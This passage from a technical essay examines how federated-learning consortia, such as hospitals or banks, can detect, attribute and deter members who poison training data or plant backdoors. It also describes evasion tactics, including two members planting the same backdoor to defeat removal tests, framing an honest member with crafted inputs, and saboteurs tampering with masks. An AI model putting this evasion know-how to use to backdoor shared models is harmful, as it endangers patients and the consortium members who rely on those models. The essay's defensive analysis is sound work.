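The second score separates the cheat from a hospital with many examples of one label, but it may not separate the cheat from a hospital with unusual images. Suppose the model misreads a child's X-ray as healthy. The children's hospital trains on hundreds of similar images, so its updates strongly affect that answer, but they may have little effect on the answer for random noise. Its first score would then be high and its second low, as they would be for a cheat. A healthy child's X-ray would be a fairer choice for x′. Jia and colleagues found that a real image with the target label worked about as well as noise, but they did not choose that image to resemble a particular client's images.

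Other methods make it even easier to blame an honest hospital. *TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) traces a prediction back through the parts of the neural network that produced it and ranks the clients by their contribution. It treats a client as responsible for a prediction if that client trained on examples of the predicted label. Such a client deserves credit when the prediction is correct, but when it is wrong, the client with the most examples of that label may rank first even if it did nothing wrong.

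To test the method on mistaken predictions, Gill and colleagues gave false labels to one client in ten. With slides of bowel tissue, for example, that client labelled cancer-associated tissue as fat. The method found the faulty client every time on four sets of images, two of them medical, and 94% to 100% of the time on text. Every test included a faulty client, but the method ranks clients by shares that add up to one, so it would rank a client first even if none were faulty.

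*FedDebug* instead treats the majority's behaviour as normal. It feeds random images to the clients' models, compares which neurons respond, and flags the client whose model differs most. In groups of ten, 30 and 50 clients, it found the faulty client every time when that client had changed all its labels. When only 40% of the labels were changed, the success rate in groups of ten was about 58% for one type of network and 87.5% for another.

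Judging members against the majority works poorly when honest members differ. Gill and colleagues ran *FedDebug*'s method on medical images with the labels spread very unevenly between clients, and it never found the faulty one. They acknowledge that the method was designed for a different problem. The method also uses a random image only if at least four or five clients give the same answer to it. In a consortium of five hospitals with one cheat, either all four honest hospitals would have to agree, or the cheat would have to be among those agreeing.

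*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids some of these false accusations by comparing each client with its own past. It predicts a client's next update from its earlier ones and treats a sudden change as a sign of an attack. This makes it less likely to flag a children's hospital whose updates differ from the general hospitals' in every round but change little over time. It also compares clients with each other on several narrower measures. When data varied between clients, it caught more than 96.88% of malicious updates on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.67% of honest ones.

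This works if honest data change slowly. If a hospital buys a new scanner or opens a children's ward halfway through training, its data would change suddenly, and Zhang and colleagues accept that they "sacrifice" such clients to keep poison out. A member that cheats from the first round has no earlier honest updates to compare with. The method also checks each round separately, so even a low rate of false flags adds up. Over 100 rounds with four honest members, a rate of 2.67% would produce about 11 false flags, which may be acceptable if a flag only excludes an update, but is too many if a flag is grounds for accusing a hospital of fraud.

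A hospital with faulty labels is in a different position because its updates did cause the error. In one attack that Jia and colleagues tested, malicious clients added pictures of unripe bananas labelled "cucumber". A client whose staff mistook the bananas for cucumbers would send the same updates and get the same scores. The second finding would be correct in both cases, and only evidence from inside the organisation could settle the third.

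### Why some detectors miss data poisoning

Another detection method looks for updates that the prescribed code could not have produced. FLDetector, which Jia and colleagues used for comparison, flags clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. An engineer who invents an update is likely to break the pattern of honest training. But someone who poisons the data still runs the prescribed code, so the update is consistent with earlier ones.

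FLDetector missed all 20 malicious clients on CIFAR10 when they added mislabelled images but otherwise followed the code, and it flagged 64 of the 80 honest clients. But in one test on MNIST, it found 19 of 20 clients that had planted a backdoor through their data and flagged only three honest ones. A check for departures from the code can therefore detect clients that poison their data, but not reliably.

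Stronger proof that the code ran correctly does not solve this problem. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents ZkAudit, in which a trainer proves mathematically, without revealing the data, that it ran the agreed training on a fixed dataset. According to the paper, this does not protect against data poisoning, because the dataset may be false.

### Signatures, snapshots and reruns

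The hospitals can also collect evidence that does not depend on statistics. Each kind answers a narrow question.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed update | Someone with the hospital's key sent this update | Who used the key, and whether the update was honest |
| Stored updates and models | How the coordinator combined the updates | Why an update was harmful |
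| Data snapshot | The hospital's records have not changed since the snapshot | Whether the records were true |
| Rerun of one round | The prescribed code turns these records into this update | Whether the records were true |
| New training run without one hospital | The fault depends on that hospital's part in training | Whether anyone intended it |

A hospital signs each update with a secret key that only it should hold, and others can check the signature without the key. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proves that its system excludes updates from anyone without a valid credential, but makes no claim about the quality of the updates it admits. Signatures also prevent the coordinator from inventing an update and attributing it to a hospital. The signature should cover the round number and the starting model as well as the update, or someone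 could present a genuine update as belonging to a different round.

*AuditFL* (2026) adds a shared ledger that records a fingerprint of each signed update, a short code that changes if anyone alters the update. Members can then repeat the coordinator's calculation and check the result. The coordinator can still leave out an update it received. The ledger also does not hold the updates themselves, so someone has to store them. *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2026) describes a log of each decision to admit an organisation to a training session, with the time and the reason. This log helps establish which organisations were present, but not what they did.

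A consortium that deletes its logs too soon may lose the updates that planted a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues found that most backdoors took hold within about 30 rounds and then lasted for more than 200. If the coordinator keeps only the last 100 rounds, the harmful updates could be gone before anyone notices the backdoor. If it saves only every tenth round, it will have about three of those 30 rounds on file.

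Each hospital can take a snapshot of its data by publishing a cryptographic commitment before training, which prevents it from changing the records unnoticed but doesn't reveal them. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes how a system called Cerebro uses such commitments. If the model behaves strangely, any party can call for an audit, and all parties must then resubmit their data to be checked against their commitments. A dishonest member can claim to have lost its data, and the others cannot disprove it. The data may really be gone, because privacy law can require an owner to delete records after training (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, *UTrace*, 2024).

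With the snapshot, the signed update and the starting model, an auditor can supervise a rerun of one round at the hospital. The hospital must also have fixed the training code's random choices in advance, such as the order of the images. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) includes a commitment to the randomness for later audits. If the rerun gives a different update, the hospital either sent something that the code did not produce or used other data. Hardware may cause small differences, but not a change from +0.03 to −0.90.

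If the rerun gives the same update, the auditor has to examine the records. A random sample may miss the poison. If 10 of a hospital's 1,000 X-rays are false, a sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing them all. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (2018) describes a system that stores the source, label and fingerprint of every training example. After a wrong prediction, investigators look for the examples that most resemble the misread image and ask the contributors for only those. A radiologist could then check a few dozen X-rays instead of a thousand.

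The most direct test of the second finding is to train again without the suspect. After FLForensics found 18 of 20 malicious clients in one CIFAR10 test, Jia and colleagues removed the clients it flagged and trained a new model. The backdoor's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly. Cerebro uses a similar audit, which removes one party at a time. Five hospitals would need five complete training runs, and *FedDebug* warns that participants may no longer have the data they used in earlier rounds.

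Two hospitals can defeat this test by planting the same backdoor. When the auditor removes one, the other's records keep the backdoor working, so each appears innocent. Rose and colleagues show that tracing by removal can fail completely in this way, even in an idealised setting. Their method compares the misread input with each data owner's training examples, so it does not depend on removing anyone. With five hospitals, an auditor could also remove every possible pair in turn, but that takes another ten training runs.

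### Framing a member

Rose and colleagues warn that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent data owner, and that someone could submit a misleading report to incriminate one. A rival could search for an image that gives the children's hospital a high first score and a low second one, then report it as a suspicious error. Jia and colleagues leave such crafted inputs to future work. Rose and colleagues suggest using cryptographic commitments to defend against malicious reports. For example, a hospital might have to show that it had the X-ray and the model's answer on file before the inquiry began.

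*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey of attacks and accountability, notes that a dishonest coordinating server can also change members' weights, collude with some members or give members different versions of the model. If hospital A alone receives an altered model, its honest update may look strange next to the other four hospitals' updates. The hospitals can detect the altered model by comparing fingerprints of the model each received, but only if they contact each other without going through the coordinator.

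An intruder who steals a hospital's key can sign a false update in its name. The signature would be valid, and the influence scores would correctly trace the poisoning to the update submitted under that hospital's name. A rerun might clear the hospital, because its own records and the prescribed code would produce a different update. A rerun would not clear a hospital that trained on false records from a laboratory it trusted. In that case, the signature, the snapshot, the rerun and the influence scores would all be consistent with the hospital having poisoned the model itself.

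## Secure aggregation and the loss of attribution

Most tracing methods need a record of what each member sent, but members have good reason to hide their updates, which can reveal the data behind them. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter et al., 2021) cites attacks that reconstructed clients' training data from their updates. Since the coordinator is usually a member too, a bank's updates could reveal information about its customers to a rival.

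Secure aggregation protects members by showing the coordinator only the sum of their updates, and it does not change the final model. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) contrasts it with differential privacy, which adds noise and often makes the model much less useful.

### Three banks and their masks

Suppose banks A, B and C have updates of +3, +5 and +4 thousandths for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 40 for A and B, 17 for A and C, and 25 for B and C. In each pair, the bank earlier in the alphabet adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

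| Bank | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +40 + 17 | 60 |
| B | +5 | −40 + 25 | −10 |
| C | +4 | −17 − 25 | −38 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The coordinator learns that the updates add up to 12 but not what any bank contributed. Real protocols use new masks for every parameter in every round. Their arithmetic also wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked number could have come from any update.

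Now suppose C sends a false update of −90. Its masked number is −132 and the total is −82. The coordinator can detect a problem, but it would have received the same total if A had sent −91 and the other two had been honest. It can discard the round, but it cannot identify which member to exclude. It also cannot use the median or Krum in their ordinary form, because both need the individual updates.

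Bank A knows slightly more, because it can subtract its own +3 from the total and find that B and C together contributed −85. It knows that it is innocent, but it can't prove this to the others or tell which of them cheated. In a consortium of only two members, secure aggregation wouldn't hide their updates from each other, because each could work out the other's in the same way.

A dishonest member can also tamper with the masks. If C subtracts 30 instead of 25 for the mask it shares with B, the total falls by 5 although no member has falsified its update. Lycklama and colleagues point out that the original protocol protects privacy but doesn't guarantee a correct total. Their system detects masks that don't cancel, then abandons the round and continues with other clients. A consortium of five has no other clients, so a saboteur could keep stopping the training without revealing its identity.

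### Overlapping groups

The coordinator can narrow down the suspects by asking for sums over several smaller groups. Suppose five hospitals, A to E, are arranged in a ring, and each adds its update to the next one's. Their honest updates, in hundredths, are +2, +4, +2, 0 and +3, but E may send −90 instead.

| Sum | All honest | E cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A + B | 6 | 6 |
| B + C | 6 | 6 |
| C + D | 2 | 2 |
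| D + E | 3 | −90 |
| E + A | 5 | −88 |

Exactly two sums look wrong, and E is the only hospital in both. But the five sums also reveal every update:

A = ½ × [(A + B) − (B + C) + (C + D) − (D + E) + (E + A)]

With honest updates this gives ½ × (6 − 6 + 2 − 3 + 5) = 2, which is A's update. Subtracting it from A + B gives B's update, and the others follow in the same way around the ring. Using the ring to identify the cheat therefore reveals every update and removes all the privacy that secure aggregation provided.

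*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses fewer sums. It is based on group testing, in which a laboratory pools samples from several people and uses the overlaps between pools to work out who is infected. In the paper's smallest example, five members are placed in two overlapping groups, one with A, B and D and the other with B, C and E. If one member cheats and both groups' sums look wrong, the cheater must be B. If only the sum for A, B and D looks wrong, the cheater is A or D, and the coordinator can't tell which.

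They measure privacy by the smallest number of members that the coordinator can isolate by adding and subtracting group sums. In this example the number is three, so the two sums are as private as a secure sum of three members. However, the measure covers only the group sums. If the coordinator also learns the total for all five members in the same round, it can recover B's update by adding the two group sums and subtracting the total. The consortium should therefore treat the total as another sum when it designs the groups.

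Three groups can avoid this problem: A, D and E; B, D and E; and C and D. If the tests are accurate, any single cheat produces a unique pattern. For example, only the first group looks wrong if A cheats, and all three do if D cheats. No combination of the group sums and the total isolates one hospital's update. But the coordinator has four equations with five unknowns, so if it knows one update, as it does when it is also a member, it can work out the other four.

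### FedGT with 15 clients

A larger consortium has more room for such groups. In the main experiments, Xhemrishi and colleagues put 15 clients into eight groups of four, which gave the same privacy as a secure sum over four clients. The coordinator tested each group's model once, on 100 images, and excluded the clients it identified as malicious.

In one attack tested on CIFAR10, malicious clients relabelled horses as deer. When three clients, one in five, were malicious, the final model mistook 17.6% of horses for deer. FedGT reduced this to 4.9%, close to the 3.6% achieved when the coordinator knew which clients to exclude.

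The researchers also used photographs of skin lesions, which they divided between clients partly by the imaging system that took them, so the clients' data differed. For an attack that relabelled melanomas as moles, 19.5% of the group tests gave the wrong result. FedGT sometimes excluded honest clients with unusual data. With five malicious clients, one version of its decision rule excluded so many that average accuracy across the classes was 54.9%, compared with 60.3% without a defence. Accuracy was 61.4% with another version, but that version was less effective against the horse attack.

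The test used in these experiments would work poorly with the three groups suggested for five hospitals. It treats the best-performing groups as clean, so D could escape detection if it cheated and were in every group.

### Comparing rounds

Pejó and colleagues look for cheats by comparing rounds instead of groups. Their method, Quality Inference, applies when the coordinator selects only some members for each round. The coordinator measures how much the model improves in every round and scores the members that took part:

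- If a round improves the model more than the previous one did, its members gain a point.
- If a round improves the model less than the next one does, its members lose a point.
- If a round makes the model worse, its members lose a point.

Suppose members A and B raise accuracy by one percentage point in one round, and C and D raise it by three in the next. C and D each add a point to their scores, and A and B each lose one. A single comparison is weak evidence about any one member, since B may have been paired with a bad partner. Over many rounds with different partners, a member that makes its rounds worse ends up with a lower score than the others.

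Pejó and colleagues tested this with five participants, two of which trained in each of 100 rounds. One participant reversed the sign of its updates. Across four combinations of model and dataset, its average score was between −27.8 and −31.3, while the honest participants averaged between −3.0 and −4.8. With 100 participants and ten per round, the gap was 1.4 to 5 points. The method worked better in the small group, where each selected participant supplied half of a round's updates instead of a tenth.

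With only two participants in a round, each can subtract its own update from the sum and see the other's. The scoring method also has nothing to compare if every member takes part in every round, as most do in a consortium. Pejó and colleagues recommend full participation as a defence because they think the scores leak private information about members' data.

### Combining groups and rounds

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó, 2025) adapts Quality Inference to consortia in which every member trains in every round. The coordinator uses FedGT's overlapping groups, which change from round to round according to a fixed plan. It compares each group with the others in that round and with groups in the rounds before and after, then adds up each member's scores.

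The simulation had 15 clients and 20 rounds, and each training run was repeated ten times. The malicious clients shifted every label by one class. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged clients that were malicious with the share of malicious clients that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The one-round columns show the best single round.

| Data and number of cheats | Combined scheme | FedGT, every round | Quality Inference, one round | FedGT, one round |
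|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, similar clients, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR10, similar clients, 3 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR10, differing clients, 1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR10, differing clients, 3 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Skin lesions, 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Skin lesions, 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

The combined scheme's advantage is clearest when clients' data differ, which is also the harder case for a real consortium. But an F1 score of 0.72 is too low to justify an accusation, since a method that flags the one cheat and one innocent client scores 0.67.

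Testing in every round also weakens privacy. Xhemrishi and colleagues warn that clients' models change little between rounds late in training, so the coordinator may be able to combine sums from neighbouring rounds to estimate individual models. In a consortium of five, it could collect A + B in one round, B + C in the next, and so on through E + A. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave the design of groups that prevent this to later work.

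These experiments all evaluate updates by the model's performance on ordinary images, so a backdoor triggered by a white square would go undetected. But a coordinator that kept the group sums could re-examine them once a radiologist had found the trigger. In FLForensics, a group's influence score is the sum of its members' scores, so the coordinator can calculate it without seeing any individual update. The attacker would raise the score of every group it belonged to, although honest members' scores could obscure the pattern.

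### Proofs about hidden updates

A member can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its hidden update follows a rule without revealing anything else about the update. In Lycklama and colleagues' RoFL system, each member proves that its update is within a size limit. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the sender by name.

The member first makes a binding commitment to each parameter of its update, like the commitments used for data snapshots:

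c = gʷ × hʳ

Here w is the parameter's value, r is a random mask, and g and h are public. Multiplying two members' commitments adds their values and their masks, so the server can combine all the commitments, remove the combined mask and read the total. In RoFL, each member also sends gʳ, which lets the server check that the masks add up correctly.

The size of a proof and the time needed to create and check it depend mainly on the size of the model. For 8,192 parameters, creating a proof took 5.5 seconds, checking it took 0.57 seconds, and the proof was about one megabyte. If these times grow in proportion to the number of parameters, each member would need about 11 minutes per round to create a proof for a model with a million parameters. The coordinator would need about six minutes to check five members' proofs.

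Checking a random sample of parameters reduces this overhead. The server chooses the sample after receiving the commitments, so a dishonest client can't arrange to put its oversized values outside it. If 82 of the 8,192 parameters exceed the limit and the server checks 410, it has about a 98.5% chance of finding at least one. Sampling works for a limit on each parameter, but not for a limit on the norm of the whole update.

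A proof of size would stop the update of −90 but not a false update of normal size. Lycklama and colleagues tested such attacks with 30 clients in each round. One client tried to make the model read European-style sevens, which were rare in the data, as ones. Despite a limit on the length of each update, the backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds. The same attack on ordinary sevens worked less than 10% of the time, because honest clients kept correcting it. It did work on ordinary sevens when the researchers added a pixel pattern to them, the same kind of trigger as a white square on an X-ray.

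The attack's success also depended on the share of updates that malicious clients sent. On ordinary sevens, it almost always failed at shares up to 6.6%, but worked more than half the time at 26.7%. One malicious hospital in a consortium of five would send 20%, which falls between these figures. Lycklama and colleagues consider it unlikely that attackers would be constantly present among phones, but constant presence is normal for members of a consortium.

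The rule can cover direction as well as size. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) requires each client to prove that its model is close, in both distance and direction, to a reference model that the server trains on its own clean data. This would catch some updates of normal size that point the wrong way, but it could miss a backdoor, which can be a small addition to an honest model. If the reference is (1, 0) and the cheat's model is (1, 0.5), the cosine similarity is 0.89, where 1 means an identical direction. A limit strict enough to reject this model might also reject one from a children's hospital, especially if the reference was trained on data from adult patients.

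### Members as each other's checkers

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the members check each other's proofs. Each member splits its update and proof into shares, encrypts them and gives one share to every other member. The others use their shares to test the proof and publish the results, which the coordinator combines using a code that corrects false answers. The coordinator then removes any update that fails the test and names its sender. All the messages are on a public board, so a member can show that the coordinator removed a valid update. If that happens, everyone stops.

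This protects an honest member from a false accusation by the coordinator. But the number of malicious members, m, must satisfy m < ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋, where n is the number of members and the brackets mean rounding down. A consortium therefore needs at least seven members to tolerate one malicious member. The error-correcting formula alone would allow one among five, so the stated limit may be stricter than necessary, but the paper's guarantees assume it.

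The computation should be manageable for a small group, since a round with 100 clients took 2.4 seconds on handwritten digits. In a group of seven, each member would send six shares of its update, and every share would contain as many numbers as the update. But if the group is set up to tolerate one dishonest member, any two members could pool their shares and reconstruct another member's update.

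EIFFeL can enforce any rule that the members can write as a calculation with public settings, but its proof shows only that the update follows the rule. A hospital that trains on 400 falsely labelled X-rays can still send an update that follows the rule and has a valid proof.

### Opening a commitment after a dispute

The commitments are also useful after training. Suppose the coordinator stores each hospital's signed commitments, and a radiologist discovers the white-square backdoor two months later. An independent auditor could ask each hospital to reveal its updates and masks, then check them against the commitments. Unlike the tracing methods that need visible updates, this keeps the updates hidden unless there is a dispute.

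The hospitals could reveal even less. In the earlier FLForensics example, the gradient was (−2, 1) and the hospital's update was (0.3, −0.1). Commitments hold whole numbers, so the hospital would commit to the update in tenths, as 3 and −1. The auditor can raise the first commitment to the power −2 and multiply it by the second, which gives a commitment to −2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = −7. The hospital opens only this combined commitment, and the auditor learns that the update added 0.7 to the influence score at that checkpoint.

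The auditor would request two such numbers per saved round, one for the white-square X-ray and one for a comparison image. It should also limit its requests, because each answer reveals a little about the update, and enough answers would reveal all of it. RoFL is meant for checking updates during training, but the way the commitments combine also makes this use possible.

The storage needed for RoFL's commitments is manageable for five hospitals. The commitments take up 64 bytes per parameter, so a model with a million parameters needs 64 megabytes per hospital per round. Saving every tenth round of 100 would take 3.2 gigabytes across all five hospitals. Each hospital must also keep its own updates and masks so that it can answer questions about them later.

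Like a signed update, an opened commitment can't show whether the hospital knew that its records were false.

### Attested code

A trusted execution environment offers a different solution. It is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it runs. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The members then compare this fingerprint with that of the program they agreed on, a check called attestation.

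The members would encrypt their updates so that only the attested program running at the coordinator could read them. The program could then apply centred clipping, save every update in encrypted form and calculate influence scores after a complaint. It would release the shared model each round, but it would release evidence about a member only under conditions agreed in advance. The coordinator's staff would never see an update, even if the coordinator were a competitor.

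The members would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and check the program carefully. Researchers have found hardware flaws that let a machine's owner read supposedly protected memory. The owner can also switch the machine off or withhold a member's message, although the program could refuse to finish a round until all five signed updates arrived.

Attestation at a member can prove that an update came from the prescribed training code. The engineer who reverses an update and multiplies it by 30 could not get a valid signature for the result. The code could also count the records it loads, so a hospital with 1,000 X-rays could no longer simply claim 6,000, though it could still inflate the count by loading copies or invented records.

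Attested training code, like the proofs in ZkAudit, does not stop data poisoning, because the hospital still supplies the records. This gap matters more once the consortium limits the size of updates. When Lycklama and colleagues increased the number of attackers under such a limit, data poisoning achieved at least 60% of the backdoor success of model poisoning. Blocking false updates would therefore leave much of the threat in place.

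Attestation makes a later investigation easier. If the attested code also signs a fingerprint of the records it used, the auditor knows which records produced the update and can check whether they are accurate without rerunning the round.

### What would suit five members

An attested coordinator comes closest to keeping both confidentiality and attribution in a consortium of five. It lets the consortium use robust aggregation and the influence scores without showing anyone the updates. If each hospital also ran attested training code, investigators would only need to search for false records.

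If the members don't trust the hardware, proofs of update size combined with stored commitments are probably the best alternative. The proofs block oversized updates during training, and the commitments let an auditor trace a backdoor afterwards. But the coordinator couldn't run a median or centred clipping in the ordinary way, so a false update within the size limit would enter the model. Group sums are a weaker choice for five members because they reveal too much to a coordinator that already knows its own update. They suit a consortium of 15 or more, mainly for deciding whom to investigate.

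Stored commitments also depend on the members' cooperation, since a hospital can claim to have lost its masks just as it can claim to have lost its data. Before training, the members would have to agree on how long to keep the masks, who may demand that a commitment be opened, and what happens to a hospital that refuses.

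## Whether contracts, audits and law deter

Evidence against a cheat deters only if a penalty follows from it. A member that coldly weighs up costs and benefits will stay honest if:

gain from cheating < penalty × chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance of enforcement

Detection means that the other members notice the poisoning, attribution means that they prove who did it, and enforcement means that the culprit is penalized. The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

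In an invented example, a lender could gain 2 million by spoiling its rivals' model of loan defaults, and the penalty is 20 million. If the three chances are 50%, 50% and 30%, the lender pays in 7.5% of cases. Its expected penalty is then 1.5 million, so cheating is still worthwhile. If better records raise the chance of attribution from 50% to 90%, the lender pays in 13.5% of cases and its expected penalty rises to 2.7 million, which is more than it would gain. The lender breaks even if it pays in 10% of cases, which is the gain divided by the penalty.

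The consortium could instead raise the penalty above 26.7 million and leave its records as they are, but this would also increase the risk for honest members. If an honest lender has a 2% chance of being blamed for something it didn't do, and the chance of enforcement is again 30%, a 20 million penalty costs it 120,000 on average. Better attribution deters cheats and should also lower this cost.

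Poisoning that usually goes unnoticed is much harder to deter. With a 5% chance of detection, 90% attribution and 30% enforcement, the expected penalty is 270,000, and the full penalty would have to exceed 148 million to deter the attack. Deterrence is therefore weakest against poisoning that slightly reduces accuracy or plants a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

### Covert security

Cryptographers have built this reasoning into protocols that let several parties compute a joint result from private inputs. Early protocols either assumed that everyone follows the instructions or were too slow to use because they withstood any kind of cheating. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) proposed a compromise for companies and institutions that would cheat if they could get away with it but want to avoid the embarrassment of being caught. Its protocols guarantee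 that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor.

In the two-party protocol, one party prepares an encrypted version of the calculation and the other runs it. To discourage tampering, the first party has to prepare two copies. The second party opens one at random to inspect it, then runs the other. A cheat who corrupts one copy escapes half the time, so the deterrence factor, which is the chance of being caught, is 50%. With ten copies, of which the second party opens nine, it is 90%. The parties can choose a higher deterrence factor by using more copies, but each extra copy takes more computation.

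Aumann and Lindell rely on lost reputation and bad press to deter cheating, and set no penalty. They accept that some parties will weigh these risks against the benefits of cheating. In their basic version, a party that catches another cheating can't prove it to anyone else, because the accuser could have invented the record of the exchange.

Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012), added a certificate that convinces outsiders such as a judge. Nobody can forge one to frame an honest party, provided that every party has registered a signing key. A rational party then stays honest if:

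deterrence factor > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f)

U_c is a party's payoff from cheating successfully, U_h its payoff from honesty, and U_f its payoff if the others catch it. For the lender, U_h is 0 and U_c is 2 million. If it keeps its gain but pays the penalty of 20 million, U_f is −18 million and the deterrence factor has to exceed 10%, the same break-even point as before. If only one partner learns of the cheating and the lender loses 3 million of business with that partner, U_f is −1 million and the factor has to exceed 67%.

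Asharov and Orlandi don't specify the penalty either. They believe that public humiliation or legal consequences deter far more than private discovery, but they don't measure this. Faust, Hazay and colleagues (2022), in *New paper accepted at PKC 2022*, think both kinds of covert security suit known parties that care about their reputation, which describes most consortium members.

Signing every message isn't enough to produce a convincing certificate of cheating. Asharov and Orlandi point out that a cheating party can stop replying when it sees that a check will expose it, which looks suspicious but proves nothing. Publishing the evidence may also reveal the honest party's private input. Their protocol therefore requires the cheating party to supply signed answers to every possible check without learning which one the honest party chose.

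A consortium could apply the same idea to audits. Each hospital would commit to its updates and records during training, and after training an auditor would choose rounds at random to rerun. If a hospital falsified 30 of 100 rounds, about as many as most backdoors needed in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ten random rounds would have about a 98% chance of including a false one. If it falsified only one round, the chance would be 10%. The auditor should therefore always rerun the last round, where a single false update does the most lasting damage. The agreement would also have to treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach, or a guilty hospital could withdraw to avoid the audit.

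However, covert security, like attested code, covers departures from the protocol but not false inputs. Even in the ideal calculation that Aumann and Lindell use as their standard of security, a dishonest party can replace its real input with a different one. A protocol with a deterrence factor of 90% might therefore have no chance of catching data poisoning.

### What consortium agreements cover

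The literature rarely discusses the contracts behind real consortia, according to *Technical insights and legal considerations for advancing federated learning in bioinformatics* (Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, 2025). In one of the paper's examples, a European pilot study, the partners signed agreements similar to those for a clinical trial at several hospitals. They were joint controllers, meaning they shared legal responsibility for how the study used patient data, and each needed approval from its ethics committee.

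Malpetti and colleagues recommend an agreement that allocates responsibility for privacy breaches, divides any intellectual property, and sets out the duties of outside firms with access to the infrastructure. It may also need a procedure for patients who withdraw consent. None of these terms addresses a member that corrupts the model, although Malpetti and colleagues warn that attacks on the training are more likely to come from members than from outsiders, and advise treating members as untrusted. The contracts that Kuo and colleagues' interviewees described come closer to addressing this threat, since they specify the training procedure and penalties for a breach.

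Ordinary commercial clauses could cover poisoning if the members drafted them to do so. The last column below lists suggestions for what each clause would need, not quotations from signed agreements.

| Clause | Usual concern | What it needs to cover poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Data warranty | The member may lawfully use its records | The labels match the original records |
| Permitted use | Nobody extracts others' data or resells the model | Members send only what the prescribed code produces |
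| Logging | Who looked at personal data | Signed updates, data fingerprints and changes to labels |
| Audit rights | Compliance with privacy and security rules | Reruns of training rounds and checks of records |
| Liability cap | Limits what a member pays for a breach | An exception for deliberate corruption |
| Indemnity | Claims after a data leak | Claims by people whom a poisoned model harmed |
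| Suspension and exclusion | Unpaid fees or privacy breaches | Suspension on strong suspicion, exclusion after proof |

The liability cap can cancel out the other deterrents. If the lender's contract caps its liability at 1 million, its expected penalty is only 135,000, even with the better records in the example. An exception to the cap for deliberate corruption restores the full penalty, but only if the other members can prove intent, which is the hardest part of an investigation.

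A consortium could instead make each member pay for any false update signed with its key, up to a higher cap, whoever sent it. This gives a hospital a strong reason to protect its key and supervise its engineers. But the hospital would also have to pay for an attack by an intruder, so it may refuse to join unless it can insure against the risk.

Members can't raise a contractual penalty without limit. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a penalty clause is unenforceable if the sum is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest. If the model is worth 3 million to the other members, a penalty of 20 million might be unenforceable. Those members would then have to prove their actual losses, which is difficult when nobody knows how accurate the model should have been.

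Suspension is easier to enforce because the coordinator can stop accepting a member's updates without going to court. But a consortium of five loses a fifth of its data when it suspends a member, if all members hold equal amounts, and a mistaken suspension harms an honest member. Keeping the suspension short while an independent investigation takes place limits both harms.

Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* that a clause in a website's terms of service won't deter a sophisticated attacker but may deter an honest security researcher. The point about attackers applies less to consortia, whose members negotiate their contracts, have lawyers read them and expect to work together again. But a strict permitted-use clause could still discourage honest testing, because a hospital engineer who sends a harmless false update to test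 the coordinator's defences could breach it. The contract should therefore allow tests that the members agree in advance.

### Auditing private records

A hospital can give an independent auditor read-only access to its records on its own premises, so the records don't have to leave the hospital. The auditor picks X-rays at random from the list the hospital committed to before training and compares each training label with the radiologist's original report. The other hospitals receive only the number of mismatches.

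Comparing the training data with the original radiology reports can reveal tampering, because someone who can edit the training set may not be able to edit the clinical record. If the reports are false too, a second radiologist would have to read the images. Malpetti and colleagues also recommend access logs and software that records where the training data came from and how the training ran.

Audits of this kind detect large changes better than small ones. If a hospital falsified 400 of its 4,000 labels, a sample of 50 would miss all of them only about 0.5% of the time. As shown earlier, a sample of the same size would probably miss ten false X-rays among 1,000. Honest labelling errors also produce mismatches. If 3% of labels are normally wrong, an auditor should expect one or two mismatches in every 50, so finding two is no evidence of fraud.

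The auditor still sees confidential data, even if the other members don't. In Europe, a hospital would need a lawful basis for giving an outsider access to patient records, and probably a data processing agreement with the auditor. Drug companies may worry more about rivals learning which compounds they are testing, so the auditor shouldn't work for any competitor.

Random audits can deter even if the consortium doesn't improve its attribution methods. In the lender example, increasing the chance of detection from 50% to 80% raises the expected penalty from 1.5 million to 2.4 million. But audits deter the lender only if it believes they can find the kind of poisoning it is considering.

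### Whether a poisoned update is a crime

Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, unauthorised access and damage are separate offences. A member that logs in to the coordinator's server with its own credentials has permission to be there, so the access offences are a poor fit. Siva Kumar and colleagues reached this conclusion about poisoning using a narrow reading of the Act, which they expected the Supreme Court to adopt. The court adopted that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

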